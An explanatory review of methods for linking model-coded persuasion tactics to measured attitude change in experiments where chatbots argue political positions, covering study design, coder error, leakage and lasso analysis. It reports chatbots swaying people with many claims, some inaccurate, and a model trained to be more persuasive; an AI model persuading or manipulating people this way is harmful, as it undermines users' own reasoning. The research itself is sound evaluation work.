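# Linking Model-Coded Persuasion Tactics to Measured Attitude Change

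## Persuasion tactics, attitude change and how the two are measured

Research on AI persuasion studies how much a conversation with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what people think. Experiments published in 2025 showed that a few minutes of chat can move political attitudes by several points on a 100-point scale. It is harder to identify which part of a conversation changed someone's mind, because a model may cite statistics, tell a story, praise the user and appeal to fairness in the same exchange. Each of these is a tactic, a describable way of trying to persuade.

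Separating them requires measuring both how much of each tactic a conversation contains and how far the participant's attitude moved. Researchers usually measure tactics with a model coder, a second language model that reads the transcript and gives it a tactic score, either a rating (0, 0.5 or 1) or a count. They measure attitude change with a survey. The field's best-known finding, that dense factual argument often moves attitudes more than psychological techniques do, depends on relating the two measurements, and some ways of relating them are better than others.

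### A typical experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest studies of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the UK, and its procedure is close to standard. Participants came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Each passed a short writing test, answered questions about themselves and received one political issue at random. They rated their agreement with three statements on that issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box. A computer then randomly assigned each person a condition, which determined the model they would talk to, the persuasion strategy in its instructions and whether it would know anything about them. The chat lasted two to ten turns, averaging seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements. A control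 group answered the same questions without a persuasive conversation in between.

Suppose 1,000 people talk with a model that argues for a higher fuel tax, and another 1,000 are in a control group. Both groups start at an average agreement of 45. After the chat, the first group averages 56 and the control group 47. Attitude change is the difference between a participant's answers before and after, and it averages 11 points in the first group. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups at the end, 56 − 47 = 9 percentage points. People's answers drift a little when they answer the same question twice, so without a control group the researchers would have attributed two points of drift to the model.

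An average effect of 9 points may mean that everyone moved by 9 points, or that three people in ten moved by 30 and the rest did not move. Researchers also cannot know what a particular participant would have answered without the conversation. They can therefore measure a single person's attitude change, but they can measure the persuasive effect only as a difference between groups.

A percentage point is one step out of a hundred on an attitude scale, but when the outcome is an action, it is one more person in a hundred who acts. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, for example, counted how many participants signed a real petition. As a rough benchmark, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.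 Some studies skip the second attitude question and instead ask people how persuasive they found the message. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that such ratings may overstate real persuasion.

Studies also differ in what the control group does, which changes what the result measures. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), control participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political, so that talking to a machine could not by itself account for the difference. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure in which the control chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Its experiment on the 2024 US presidential election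 had no neutral group. One chatbot argued for Kamala Harris and another for Donald Trump, so the gap between the two groups combines persuasion in both directions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, control participants received information cards that favoured one side. Its results show what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading, which is a different quantity from the 9 points in the fuel-tax example.

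### The statistical ideas

In random assignment, a computer places each participant in a group by chance, so stubborn people, trusting people and people who know the subject well are spread roughly equally across the groups. A difference between the groups afterwards comes from the conversation or from luck, and luck matters less as the groups grow. The comparison becomes less reliable if people drop out at different rates in different groups. In the 2025 UK experiments, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants left after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues reran their analyses assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main findings held.

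Tactics are not randomly assigned within a conversation, however. The model chooses them partly in response to the participant, which allows for confounders. A confounder influences both the use of a tactic and attitude change, making the two correlate. Lin and colleagues scored their transcripts for 27 tactics but deliberately left out "address objections". A model answers objections when a participant raises them, and a participant who raises many objections is probably hard to persuade. Conversations with many rebuttals could therefore show little attitude change even if every rebuttal helped.

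A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. If an instruction to use evidence persuades people because it raises the number of factual claims, the number of claims is a mediator. Mediators and confounders both correlate with the outcome, so they look alike in the data, but researchers who want an instruction's total effect should adjust for confounders and not for mediators. For example, they can compare participants who were equally argumentative. Comparing the evidence instruction with another instruction at equal numbers of claims would adjust for the mediator and remove part of the total effect.

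The regression slope, the correlation and the share of variance explained also come up often. In an invented example, the model gets a different instruction in each of four conditions. A coder counts the fact-checkable claims in every conversation, meaning statements that someone could check against evidence, whether or not they are true. This count is the conversation's information density.

| Instruction to the model | Average number of claims | Persuasive effect (points) | Effect on the fitted line |
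|---|---|---|---|
| Tell stories | 5 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Appeal to values | 10 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Debate | 15 | 7 | 9.1 |
| Cite evidence | 20 | 11 | 10.3 |

A regression fits the straight line closest to these four points. Its slope is the rise in persuasive effect for each additional claim, here 0.24 points. The correlation, here 0.65, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how tightly the points cluster around the line, however steep it is.

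The four effects average 8.5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 17. Their squared distances from the fitted line add up to 9.8. The line therefore explains 7.2 of the 17, or 42 percent of the variance, which equals the square of the correlation.

That 42 percent describes the differences between conditions. It doesn't measure how much of the persuasion came from claims; the storytelling model made only five claims and still moved people by 6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate that information density explains 44 percent of the variability in effects across their conditions is the same kind of figure. Such figures also tend to be far higher than those for individual conversations, because averaging over hundreds of people cancels out most of their individual differences. The same experiment can produce a correlation of 0.7 across group averages and 0.1 across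 single conversations.

### Three ways to link a tactic to a shift

The simplest approach compares attitude change between conversations that contain a tactic and conversations that don't. Suppose 2,000 people talk with the same model under the same instruction, and a coder scores each transcript for storytelling. Participants whose transcripts score 1 move by 12 points on average, and those whose transcripts score 0 move by 7. The stories may have caused the five-point difference. Alternatively, open, talkative participants may have mentioned their families and prompted the model to tell stories about families, and these participants might have moved further whatever it said. The method can be applied broadly because a coder can score any tactic that someone can describe, in transcripts that already exist.

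A stronger approach compares randomized conditions. Researchers randomly assign participants to eight groups, give the model a different instruction in each, and compare each group's average tactic score with its persuasive effect, as in the table above. If the groups whose models told the most stories also changed their attitudes the most, the participants' temperament would be a poor explanation, because they were assigned to groups at random. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged their data by instruction for this reason. But an instruction changes several things at once. A model instructed to tell stories may also write longer messages, sound warmer and ask fewer questions, and any of these could be causing the effect. Eight instructions also give only eight data points for estimating the relationship.

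The third approach randomizes the tactic itself. Half of the participants talk with a model that may argue as it likes, and half talk with the same model banned from telling stories. If the effects are 9 and 8.5 points, allowing stories added about half a point when the model could also use every other tactic. Lin and colleagues ran a knock-out experiment of this kind during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, banning the model from using facts. The model replaces the banned tactic with something else, so researchers have to read the transcripts to check what else the ban changed.

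The causal evidence gets stronger in that order, from comparing conversations to comparing conditions to manipulating the tactic itself, but the studies also take more work. A coder can score 27 tactics in an afternoon, while testing a ban on any one of them takes hundreds of new participants. Lin and colleagues scored all 27 but tested the removal of only two, facts and personalization (fitting the argument to the individual).

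### What older theories predict

Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* sets out an influential account of why facts often fail to change political beliefs. A truth-seeking reasoner revises a belief according to how strongly new evidence bears on it, whereas a politically motivated reasoner credits or dismisses the evidence according to whether its conclusion suits their political group. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* reports that the people who score highest on standard tests of reflective reasoning are the most polarized about climate change and gun control. On this account, a chatbot that presents opponents with many unwelcome facts should fail to persuade them, or should give the more reflective ones practice at dismissing such facts.

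Motivated reasoning predicts that people who oppose a stance will move little toward it, but in the experiments they moved a lot. In the 2025 UK study, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who disagreed with the stance at the start. Part of the gap may be arithmetic, since someone who starts at 85 has little room to rise. The theory may still hold for facts that come from a rival politician, because people have less reason to be defensive with a polite machine in a paid survey.

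Dual-process theories predict that strong arguments will persuade more than weak ones mainly among people who are paying attention. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, proposed a central route to persuasion, in which people think through the arguments, and a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. People are more likely to weigh the arguments when they have the motivation and ability to do so, such as when they care about the issue and know something about it.

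Factual claims may persuade through the central route, as arguments that people weigh, but their number can also work as a cue. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes a rule of thumb that longer messages are better. It cites an experiment in which people who seemed to rely on such rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. An association between the number of claims and attitude change is therefore consistent with either route.

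### Argument, manipulation and the claim count

The difference between the routes matters to people who test AI models for dangerous abilities. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts and sound reasons, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it. Manipulation bypasses the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They count it as harmful in itself (process harm), whether or not it also leads someone to believe or do something against their own interests (outcome harm). The EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

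Evaluators measure both what a model does and what happens to the people it talks to. If manipulative tactics reliably predicted attitude change, a laboratory could read transcripts before releasing a model and skip the expensive human experiment. Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent link. The remedy also depends on how the model persuades. A developer can train a model to stop inducing guilt or inventing deadlines. But if a model persuades by producing many relevant claims quickly, that is much the same ability that makes a chatbot useful, and it is far from clear what the developer should remove.

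Persuasion through claims can still be harmful. The count includes false claims by definition, and the fact-checking model in the 2025 UK study rated 19 percent of the claims as inaccurate. Participants seem to be poor at detecting inaccuracy. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Even if every claim is true, someone who is swayed by thirty of them without examining any has not been persuaded rationally in the DeepMind sense.

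Chatbots' accuracy may be improving. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 study, and 95.7 percent of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. But a persuader still chooses which true claims to make. Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic persuasion works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to argue for one position.

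## Turning transcripts into tactic scores

Testing whether storytelling persuades requires first deciding what counts as a story, how finely to grade it, which coder will grade it and how much of the transcript that coder may read. Some of these decisions can make a real link between a tactic and attitude change look weaker, and others can make a link appear where there is none.

### A list of 27 strategies

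Lin and colleagues drew their 27 tactics from two lists. The first was a set of 30 strategies that Hewitt and co-authors had collected in 2024 from research on political persuasion and from campaign practice. Lin and colleagues kept 15 and dropped the rest, which concerned who delivers the message (here always an AI), how someone produced it, or particular topics such as COVID-19. For the second list, they described the persuasion task to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and asked which strategies it would use. They kept 16 of the 18 it listed. Four strategies (evidence, politeness, anger and enthusiasm) were on both lists, which leaves 27.

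Tactics such as testimonials, name-calling and explicit calls to vote came from campaign research, while conversational tactics such as building rapport came from o1. In the peer review file published by *Nature*, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), two of the referees, Nai and Vargiu, called the strategy analysis "a bit like a hodgepodge". They asked whether the categories were mutually exclusive, and pointed out that some describe content and others describe form, since a rebuttal can be polite or rude. The authors replied that their aim was descriptive and that they preferred to include too much rather than too little.

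Overlap between categories causes problems in a regression, even if it is acceptable in a description. The definition of storytelling includes hypothetical scenarios, and a separate category, relatable hypotheticals, covers "what-if" situations. One passage about a family facing higher rent could raise both scores. When two scores rise and fall together, a regression cannot reliably show which one is associated with attitude change.

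GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 independently scored each conversation 0, 0.5 or 1 for each strategy. Using two coders guards against errors specific to one, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and agree on a wrong score. Comparing conditions with a known difference is a better check. When Lin and colleagues told the persuading model to avoid facts, the evidence scores fell to almost zero, and when they told it not to personalize, the personalization scores fell sharply. The coders can therefore detect large differences, but comparing conversations within one condition requires detecting small ones, which is harder.

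The scale is also coarse. A conversation with five statistics and one with thirty may both score 1 for evidence. And if a model is polite in nearly every conversation, as these models seem to have been even when not told to be, the politeness score barely varies. Its correlation with attitude change would then tend to be weak even if politeness helps.

A model arguing that Harris would lower prices and Trump would raise them is praising, attacking and contrasting at once. Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the contrast score from the praise and attack scores. They set contrast to the smaller of the two, then subtracted that amount from both.

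| Coder's scores (attack, praise) | Attack after the rule | Praise after the rule | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The paper's supplement gives a praise score of 1.0 for the third row, which breaks the pattern and is probably a misprint.) Under this rule, a conversation full of attacks scores 0 for attack if it contains as much praise, so any result for "highlight opposition negatives" is about attack without praise.

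Lin and colleagues rejected two of the tactics o1 suggested. They rejected "gradual persuasion", which works through many small steps, because the chats had only three rounds. They also rejected "address objections", because its use depends on how much the participant argues back. They called this tactic "extremely endogenous", meaning that its score comes largely from the behaviour the study is trying to explain.

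The same worry applies, less severely, to tactics that stayed on the list. Empathetic listening includes restating the participant's points, and personalization includes using their "demonstrated concerns", so both depend on what the participant has said. First-round messages averaged about 32 words in the US election experiment, 24 in Canada and 15 in Poland, and someone who types four words gives the model little to restate. Removing every tactic that depends on the participant would remove much of a list meant for conversations, so the cut-off is a matter of degree. But a link between empathetic listening and attitude change is more suspect than one between testimonials and attitude change.

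### Counting claims instead

A count has a natural unit and no upper limit, so it can distinguish a transcript with five facts from one with thirty. But it gives a trivial fact the same weight as a decisive one, and it only works for tactics that occur as separate instances, so it doesn't work for warmth.

In the 2025 UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the fact-checkable claims from every message the persuading models had written. It found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, about 0.7 per message. A version of GPT-4o with web search then looked up each claim and rated its accuracy from 0 to 100, with a short justification and links to any sources it used. Information density depends only on the extracted claims, not on their accuracy ratings.

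Whether a statement is checkable is not always obvious. One of Lin and colleagues' referees asked about the claim that Trump did an effective job of managing the COVID response, which could be a factual claim or a judgement that no fact-checker can settle. A lenient coder will count many more such statements than a strict one in an argument about a candidate's character, so two teams with different extraction prompts could report different densities for the same transcript.

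To test GPT-4o's claim counts, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 messages, chosen so that the number of claims was spread evenly from 0 to 10. The average of the fact-checkers' two counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87 (95 percent confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90).

That is a good result for a task with such unclear boundaries, but it probably overstates how well the coder does on ordinary messages. True counts spread evenly from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a correlation of 0.87 implies errors with a standard deviation of about 1.8 claims. Most messages contain at most one claim, so their true counts vary less. If the standard deviation of those counts were 1.5, errors of the same size would lower the correlation to 0.64. The errors are probably smaller in messages with few claims, so the real figure should lie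 between 0.64 and 0.87. Some of the disagreement also comes from the fact-checkers' own mistakes, which make the coder look less accurate than it is.

All 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o, though the study also used Llama, Qwen and Grok models. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a similar two-stage pipeline on human-written messages in their 2026 comparison of AI with human experts. Elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply, compared with 294 for the AI. If a coder detects claims more readily in polished AI prose than in a debater's terse sentences, coder bias accounts for part of the gap in claim counts.

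A correlation is also unaffected by scale. If a coder split every claim in two, its counts would be exactly twice the fact-checkers' and would correlate with them perfectly, but the estimated attitude change per claim would be half what it should be. The slope per claim always depends on how the particular coder counts claims.

### What random errors do to the estimate

Suppose the coder's errors are pure noise, unrelated to the true count, to the participant or to anything else. In a regression of attitude change on the measured count alone, the slope shrinks toward zero. Statisticians call this attenuation, and its size follows a simple formula:

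measured slope = true slope × r²

Here r is the correlation between the measured and true counts. It was 0.87 in the validation test, so r² is 0.76. If the true slope were 0.40 points per claim (an invented figure), the regression would give a slope of 0.40 × 0.76 = 0.30.

The shrinkage happens because conversations with very high measured counts are partly conversations that the coder overcounted. A conversation measured at 10 claims above the average is really, on average, 7.6 claims above it. Those 7.6 claims bring about 3 extra points of attitude change, and the regression spreads the 3 points over 10 measured claims. The correlation between count and attitude change shrinks less, by r instead of r². (The 0.87 describes single messages. Adding up seven messages cancels some of the noise, so the figure for whole conversations could be higher.)

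Coding errors shrink the measured difference in attitude change in a similar way. In the storytelling example from the previous section, participants moved by 12 points in conversations with stories and by 7 in conversations without. Suppose only 90 percent of the conversations the coder marks as containing stories really do, and 20 percent of those it marks as having none actually contain one. The two groups then differ in real storytelling by 70 percentage points instead of 100, and the measured gap falls from 5 points to 3.5.

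Noise matters much less when researchers compare whole conditions. Over a thousand conversations, overcounts and undercounts nearly cancel, so each condition's average count is close to correct. Attenuation is mainly a problem when comparing single conversations, where real differences are already hard to see.

Even random coding errors can push an estimate away from zero in a regression with several predictors. In a linear regression with one predictor, random errors only make the effect look smaller, which is called attenuation. Researchers sometimes assume that errors always cause attenuation, and conclude that any effect they still find must be real. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) call this a widespread misconception in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*.

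Persuasion studies are vulnerable to this because they score many tactics at once. Suppose that one standard deviation more claims moves attitudes by 4 points, message length has no effect, and the two correlate at 0.7. A computer measures length perfectly, while the coder's claim counts correlate with the true ones at 0.87. A regression on both will estimate the effect of claims at only about 2.5 points and the effect of a standard deviation of length at about 1.1 points, because length provides information about the true number of claims that the noisy count misses. In general, tactics that are easy to score tend to look more important than they are when they occur alongside tactics that are hard to score.

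### When the participant's reaction leaks into the score

Random error is the mild case. Trouble of another order begins when the coder's errors depend on the outcome.

A model might tell the same story about a nurse in two conversations. One participant replies that it has made them think again, and the other calls it irrelevant. A coder that reads both transcripts may give the first story a 1 and the second a 0.5 because the first seems to have worked, in which case the tactic score partly reflects the attitude change it is supposed to explain.

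Even a small influence of attitude change on the coder's scores can make a tactic look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 people hear equally good stories, and half of them move by 12 points and half by 2 for reasons unrelated to the stories. Among the people who moved 12 points, the coder gives 60 percent of the conversations a storytelling score of 1 and the rest 0.5. Among the people who moved 2 points, it gives 40 percent a score of 1 and the rest 0.5. Conversations scored 1 then show an average shift of 8 points, and those scored 0.5 show 6, so the two-point difference looks like an effect of better storytelling. A larger sample would make that estimate look more certain without removing the bias.

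The wording of a codebook can make this worse. In Lin and colleagues' list, building rapport "establishes trust" and politeness "reduces defensiveness". A coder that takes those phrases literally has to judge whether the participant became more trusting or less defensive, which is close to judging whether they were persuaded. Defining each tactic by what the persuader writes would be safer, for instance "mentions an interest or experience it claims to share with the participant".

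The main remedy is to hide the participant's replies and survey answers from the coder. Hackenburg and colleagues' pipeline comes close to this because it extracts claims from one persuader message at a time. Scoring a whole conversation for a tactic is riskier unless the researcher first removes the participant's side. Even then, the model's messages can reveal the participant's reaction, as when it writes "I'm glad that makes sense to you." Researchers can avoid this by scoring only the model's opening message, which it writes before the participant has reacted to anything, but this ignores most of the conversation.

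Hiding the replies also makes some tactics impossible to score, such as restating a participant's concern. A workable compromise is to show the coder what the participant wrote before each persuader message and nothing that came after it, although this still reveals the replies to earlier messages. Scoring a few hundred conversations both with and without the replies is a useful check. If a tactic's link to attitude change is much weaker when the coder can't see the replies, leakage is a likely reason.

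The choice of coder and prompt is another source of error. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) warns that language models' annotations vary considerably with the model and the prompt, which introduces systematic bias and random error into the later analysis. This variation also lets researchers influence the result, even unintentionally. Someone who tries five prompts and keeps the one with the clearest pattern has selected for errors that happen to line up with the outcome. Fixing the coder and the prompt before looking at the attitude data prevents this. Lin and colleagues did not preregister their strategy analysis, and they label it post hoc.

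A highly accurate classifier can still make systematic errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues show this with Perspective, a widely used classifier for toxic comments. On a set of 448,000 comments from news sites, it agreed with human annotators 92 percent of the time, but it was somewhat too likely to label a comment toxic when the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. In a regression using Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but that relationship disappeared with the human labels.

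### Correcting the estimate by hand

Reading 10,000 conversations by hand is impractical, but hand-coding a random 500 can be enough to correct the estimate. In the invented example, a researcher has machine counts for 10,000 conversations, draws 500 of them at random and has trained people count the claims without seeing the outcome. The researcher then runs the same regression three times.

| Conversations in the regression | Slope with machine counts | Slope with hand counts |
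|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.30 | not available |
| The random 500 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

By chance, the relationship is stronger in the 500 than in the full set, which affects both slopes calculated from the 500. The difference between those two slopes, 0.10, estimates how much the coder's errors distort the result. Adding it to the slope from the full set gives 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, the true value.

This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, a family of statistical methods that combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. Design-based supervised learning applies the correction to individual labels. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) presents it for social scientists who label documents with language models. If each document has a one in twenty chance of being hand-coded, every error the hand-coders find counts twenty times, because it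 stands in for nineteen similar errors in unchecked documents. That version deals with machine-coded outcomes, whereas a tactic score is a predictor. The lecture slides *LLMs for Social Science* note that the method works for predictors too and cite a more general treatment by Egami, Hinck, Stewart and Wei (2024).

Neither method needs a theory of how the machine coder goes wrong. The correction works in large samples whether the machine's errors are random, biased or contaminated by the participants' replies, as long as the hand-coded conversations are a random draw and the human coders do not make the same errors. However, the correction makes the estimate less precise. If attitude change has a standard deviation of 20 points and the true count has one of 10 claims, the uncorrected slope from 10,000 conversations has a standard error of about 0.02 but is biased. The corrected slope has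 a standard error of about 0.05. Using only the 500 hand-coded conversations would give about 0.09, so adding the machine counts roughly halves the standard error.

Other methods model the errors explicitly. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared four correction methods on simulated data. Two of them worked when the machine-coded variable was a predictor with systematic errors, as with leaky tactic scores. One was multiple imputation, which fills in the missing hand codes with several plausible values, and the other was their own maximum likelihood method. They conclude that even a biased classifier of modest accuracy can be useful if researchers have good validation data and use it to correct the result.

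Few studies correct for classification errors. In a review of 48 studies that used automated text classification, 85 percent reported measures of accuracy such as precision or recall, but only one used a correction. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) similarly argue to economists that a language model's measurements do not support valid estimates by themselves.

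The 198 messages from the UK study help validate GPT-4o as a coder by showing that its counts track those of professionals. They could not correct the study's main estimates for coding errors, because they are single messages rather than whole conversations and come from one model in one part of the study. A sample used for correction has to cover every condition in the analysis, since the coder may err more in some conditions than in others.

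Hand codes also have limits. Two trained coders will usually agree on how many statistics a message contains, but they may well disagree on whether it stimulates enthusiasm. The correction replaces the machine's standard with the coders' standard, so if coders apply a category inconsistently, the corrected estimate for that category is less meaningful.

### Who can recode the transcripts

Outsiders mostly cannot do these checks because they don't have the transcripts. Lin and colleagues published their numerical data and analysis code but release the transcripts only on request, after considering who is asking and why. For the 2026 comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts and the measures they computed from the rest. They cannot share the other transcripts because of a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where several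 of them work.

Their reasons are serious, because the transcripts often contain personal data, and conversations labelled with how much each person's attitude changed can be used to train a more persuasive model. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 such conversations to train a model that picks the most promising reply, which made open-source chatbots 2.3 points more persuasive.

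Another team can use the published scores to rerun the regression, try different controls and check the arithmetic. It would need the restricted transcripts to score them again with a different definition of storytelling or with the participants' replies hidden, or to hand-code a random sample of 500. The original authors could do some of this for other teams, for example by running an outside team's coding prompt on the transcripts and releasing only the scores.

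## Comparing conversations to see which tactics go with larger shifts

Once every transcript has tactic scores, researchers can check whether people's attitudes shifted more in conversations that contained more of a tactic. They usually use a regression, because it can compare conversations on many tactics at once. The best-documented example is Lin and colleagues' experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, partly because *Nature* published the referees' objections to the tactic analysis and the replies.

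### The 2024 election experiment

Lin and colleagues recruited Americans from two online panels in late August and early September 2024. Participants rated their candidate preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the pro-Harris or the pro-Trump chatbot, and to a conversation about either policy or the candidates' personal qualities. Participants chose the issue or quality that mattered most to them from a list of 19 and wrote two short answers about it. The chatbot received these answers along with the person's preference score, voting intention and stated chance of voting. It could also use web search results when a second AI agent judged that a search would help. Of the 2,457 people who completed the initial questions, 2,306 finished the study.

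After three rounds of messages, people who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked with the pro-Harris one (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). That gap combines the effects of both chatbots, so each moved its audience by roughly 1.4 points if the two were equally effective. The gap was about 3.8 points in conversations about policy and 1.9 in those about personal qualities.

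These shifts are small, which makes it hard to tell which of the 27 tactics go with larger ones. The published regression implies that final answers had a standard deviation of about 10.5 points among people with the same starting preference in the same condition. With 2,306 conversations, the estimate for any one tactic therefore has a standard error of at least 0.22 points per standard deviation of the tactic score. To be distinguishable from chance, a one-standard-deviation increase in a tactic's score would need to go with an extra shift of about 0.45 points, roughly a third of the average shift.

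### The regression equation

In its basic form, the regression is

change = a + b × starting attitude + c × condition + d₁ × tactic 1 + … + d₂₇ × tactic 27 + error

Change is the participant's movement toward the position the chatbot argues for. If tactic 1 is evidence, d₁ is how many more points of change go with a one-unit higher evidence score among people with the same starting attitude, condition and scores on the other 26 tactics. The error covers everything the equation leaves out, such as mood or an accidental movement of the slider. If researchers use the final attitude as the outcome instead of the change, b rises by exactly 1 in an ordinary regression and every d stays the same.

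The equation has to include the starting attitude because it affects both which tactics the chatbot uses and how far the person can move. In the US experiment, Lin and colleagues told the chatbot to encourage voting among people who already favoured its candidate and to discourage it among people who favoured the opponent. Supporters also had less room to move, since many were already at or near the end of the scale. Suppose 1,000 supporters move by 1 point and 1,000 opponents by 4, whatever the chatbot writes, and it calls on people to vote in 60 percent of the supporters' conversations and 10 percent of the opponents'. People who received a call to vote would then move by 1.4 points on average, and everyone else by 3.1. Calls to vote would appear to reduce persuasion, although they had no effect. Comparing supporters only with supporters, and opponents only with opponents, removes this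 false effect. Including the starting attitude in the regression does approximately the same.

The regression also controls for the assigned condition, for a similar reason. A conversation about taxes offers more occasions for evidence than one about charisma, and the policy conversations also moved people further. Without a term for the topic, the estimated effect of evidence would include some of the advantage of discussing policy. Lin and colleagues controlled for the chatbot's side, the topic, the starting preference and every interaction among the three, for a total of seven terms. The interactions are necessary because someone with a starting score of 90 supports the chatbot's candidate in the pro-Trump condition but opposes the chatbot's candidate in the pro-Harris condition.

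### Choosing among 27 tactics

Testing 27 tactics separately can easily produce false discoveries. If no tactic were related to attitude change, and the tests were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold about 75 percent of the time. Putting all 27 into one ordinary regression doesn't solve this problem, and overlapping tactics such as storytelling and relatable hypotheticals make the regression's estimates unstable.

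Lin and colleagues used the lasso, a regression that penalizes large coefficients. An ordinary regression picks the coefficients that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. The lasso picks those that minimize

half the average squared error + λ × (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d₂₇|)

where λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. A tactic that improves the predictions by less than its penalty gets a coefficient of exactly zero. Researchers standardize the scores first, so that each coefficient means points of attitude change per standard deviation of the tactic. If the standardized scores are also uncorrelated, each coefficient simply moves toward zero by λ and stops if it gets there. An invented example with λ = 0.4:

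| Tactic | Ordinary regression | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Politeness | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Storytelling | 0.2 | 0 |
| Stirring anger | −0.3 | 0 |

Standardizing puts all the tactics on one scale, but it makes the lasso shrink the coefficients of rare ones proportionally more. Suppose two tactics each add 5 points whenever the chatbot uses them, and one appears in half of all conversations while the other appears in 1 percent. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1, so their standardized coefficients are 2.5 and 0.5, and a λ of 0.4 reduces them to 2.1 and 0.1. A slightly larger λ would reduce the rare tactic's coefficient to zero, even though the tactic is just as effective when used. A zero from the lasso therefore means that a tactic didn't help predict attitude change in this set of conversations, possibly only because the chatbot seldom used it.

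Overlap can also give a tactic a misleading coefficient of zero. If two tactics nearly always appear together, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps depends on small chance variations in the data. In the US experiment, this was less of a problem than the overlapping definitions might suggest. The highest correlation between any two strategies was 0.57. The largest variance inflation factor, which measures how much a predictor's overlap with the others increases the variance of its coefficient, was 2.67, so the standard error was about 1.6 times what it would be with no overlap.

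The lasso in the US study had 35 predictors: the 27 tactics, the accuracy of the chatbot's statements and the seven control terms. The penalty applies to control terms too, unless the analyst exempts them. When the penalty shrinks the coefficient of the starting attitude, the regression adjusts too little for it, and the coefficient of a correlated tactic, such as calls to vote, can reflect part of the starting attitude's association with the outcome.

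The analyst still has to choose λ. With no penalty, the regression fits accidental patterns along with real ones, a problem called overfitting. Among 2,306 people, 35 predictors with no real connection to attitude change would explain about 1.5 percent of its variance by chance. That is about five times the 0.3 percent that would be explained by a tactic that truly adds 0.6 points per standard deviation.

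Cross-validation finds a suitable λ by testing predictions on conversations left out when fitting the regression. Lin and colleagues split the conversations into ten groups, or folds, of about 230, fitted the lasso to nine of them and predicted attitude change in the tenth. They repeated this until every group had been tested once, then did the same for other values of λ. Accidental patterns in nine groups rarely recur in the tenth, so the lasso predicts badly when λ lets too many of them into the model.

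This protects against chance but not against confounding. If talkative people both receive more evidence and change their attitudes more, that pattern appears in all ten groups, so the model can predict well even if the evidence didn't cause the change. The λ that predicts best also usually keeps a few irrelevant tactics, and ordinary confidence intervals are not valid for coefficients that the lasso has selected from the same data. The selected tactics are therefore best treated as a shortlist for further testing.

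### Which tactics went with larger shifts

The chatbots mostly argued politely, cited evidence and tailored their arguments to the person, and these tactics also predicted larger shifts. Vargiu and Nai describe factual information as one of the strongest predictors. Personalization was strongly predictive too, but only when it meant responding to a person's own arguments and concerns. In the replies published in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues distinguish this from matching a message to someone's values or identity, which most earlier research had studied.

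Storytelling, negativity and stirring anger did not predict larger shifts. Vargiu and Nai add that the chatbots made less use of emotional appeals, explicit calls to vote and attempts to pre-empt objections, and that these tactics were less persuasive.

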